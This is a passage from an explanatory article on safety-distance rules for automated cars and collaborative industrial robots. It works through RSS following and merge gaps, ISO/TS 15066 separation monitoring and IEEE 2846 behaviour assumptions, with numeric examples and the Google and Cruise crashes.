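Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a 1-second reaction time, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8. The rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres before braking, reaching 22 metres per second, and 22²/8 = 60.5 metres while braking. The front car travels 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. In the worst case the cars stop just short of touching, so a planner that must keep some distance between the stopped cars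 has to add that distance to the gap.

The required gap depends heavily on these constants. If the rear car does not accelerate while reacting, and both cars brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel and the gap is only 20 metres.

#### The same rule in a merge

RSS also requires a car entering a lane to leave the driver behind enough room to brake. The same formula gives this distance, with that driver's car as the rear one. On the slip road, where everyone travels at 4 metres per second, the constants above give 8.5 metres. With that distance at both ends, a 5-metre car needs a gap of 22 metres instead of 7. The drivers already in the lane break the rule by keeping only 3 metres between bumpers, and a car that followed it strictly would probably stay on the ramp.

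The Google crash shows that whether the formula allows a move can depend heavily on the constants. If the bus held 15 mph, it covered about 20 metres in the last three seconds. Allowing for a car about 5 metres long, the gap was at most about 15 metres when the test driver judged that the bus would yield. With the constants used above, the formula requires 17 metres and would have ruled out the move. But if the bus does not accelerate during its driver's reaction time, the formula requires only 12 metres, and the car might have gone ahead.

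#### The reaction that remains in the rule

The cut-in rule relies on the driver behind reacting within ρ and then braking at a rate of at least *b*, even though it contains no learned model of that reaction. Suppose a car cuts in and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind, travelling at 20 metres per second, is looking at a phone and keeps a constant speed for 2.5 seconds before braking at 4 metres per second squared. Avoiding a collision would require a gap of 75 metres, which is 18.5 metres more than the RSS distance.

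Under RSS, the driver with the phone would be responsible for that crash. RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, and that no crashes happen if everyone follows the rules. This is a weaker goal than keeping the required distance whatever others do, and it may not reassure passengers much.

Still, an optimiser has less room to exploit a fixed assumption than a learned response model. It will bring the car right up to the RSS limit when that saves time, but it cannot make the rule assume harder braking by the driver behind by choosing an unusual manoeuvre. An engineer can also read and dispute the assumption, which is difficult with a neural network.

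The following-distance rule can also fail because of the ego car. If a wet road limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 76.7 metres, about 20 more than the rule provided. If the car ahead hits something and stops instantly, the ego car needs 81.5 metres. The rule also depends on measured positions and speeds, which are hardest to get right for partly hidden vehicles like the articulated bus.

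### The separation rule for industrial robots

Factories use a comparable rule for robots that work near people without a fence. It comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), whose requirements the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 absorbed. Under this rule, called speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum separation is the sum of:

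- the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
- the distance the robot covers while braking
- an allowance for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it
- allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer assumes the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking. With 0.2 metres for the remaining allowances, the separation must be 1.09 metres. If the robot moves at a quarter of that speed, with the same reaction time and braking rate, the required separation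 falls to about 0.51 metres, so the robot can keep working slowly as someone comes near.

This rule is stricter than RSS about other people's behaviour because it does not rely on the person to slow down or step aside, whereas RSS relies on the driver behind to brake. It also has explicit terms for measurement error, which the RSS formula lacks. It can fail when someone runs, since a person moving at 3 metres per second would cover 0.56 metres more than the designer allowed for in the first example.

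The stricter rule is practical in a factory because stopping a robot loses production but is usually safe, unlike stopping a car in a traffic lane. A car that applied the robot rule to every nearby vehicle would be a worst-case planner and would rarely merge.

### Which behaviour should a car allow for?

The IEEE 2846 standard, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), addresses this choice for road vehicles. It sets out which assumptions about other road users engineers must consider when building a safety model for common situations, such as following a car or meeting one at a junction. These assumptions are limits on reasonably foreseeable behaviour, including how fast another road user may travel, how hard they may accelerate or brake, how sharply they may change direction and how long they may take to respond. Engineers can build models such as RSS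 on limits of this kind, and can also use them to define the motions a safety filter guards against.

IEEE 2846 does not prescribe the numbers, so one company could assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared while another assumes 10. In the example at 20 metres per second, the first company's cars would keep 56.5 metres away and the second's would keep 61.5. Data can help choose a limit, but someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it.

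The Cruise crash of 2022 shows how hard that decision can be. Drivers often speed, so an oncoming car at 40 mph in a 25 mph lane seems reasonably foreseeable. A car that goes straight on from a right-turn lane is less common, and Cruise called the event exceptional. Including it in the limits would make an automated car turning left wait longer at many junctions, because it must leave room for every oncoming car in a turn lane to go straight. If the limits exclude it, the automated car can satisfy every assumption in its safety model and still be in the path of a car that does this.
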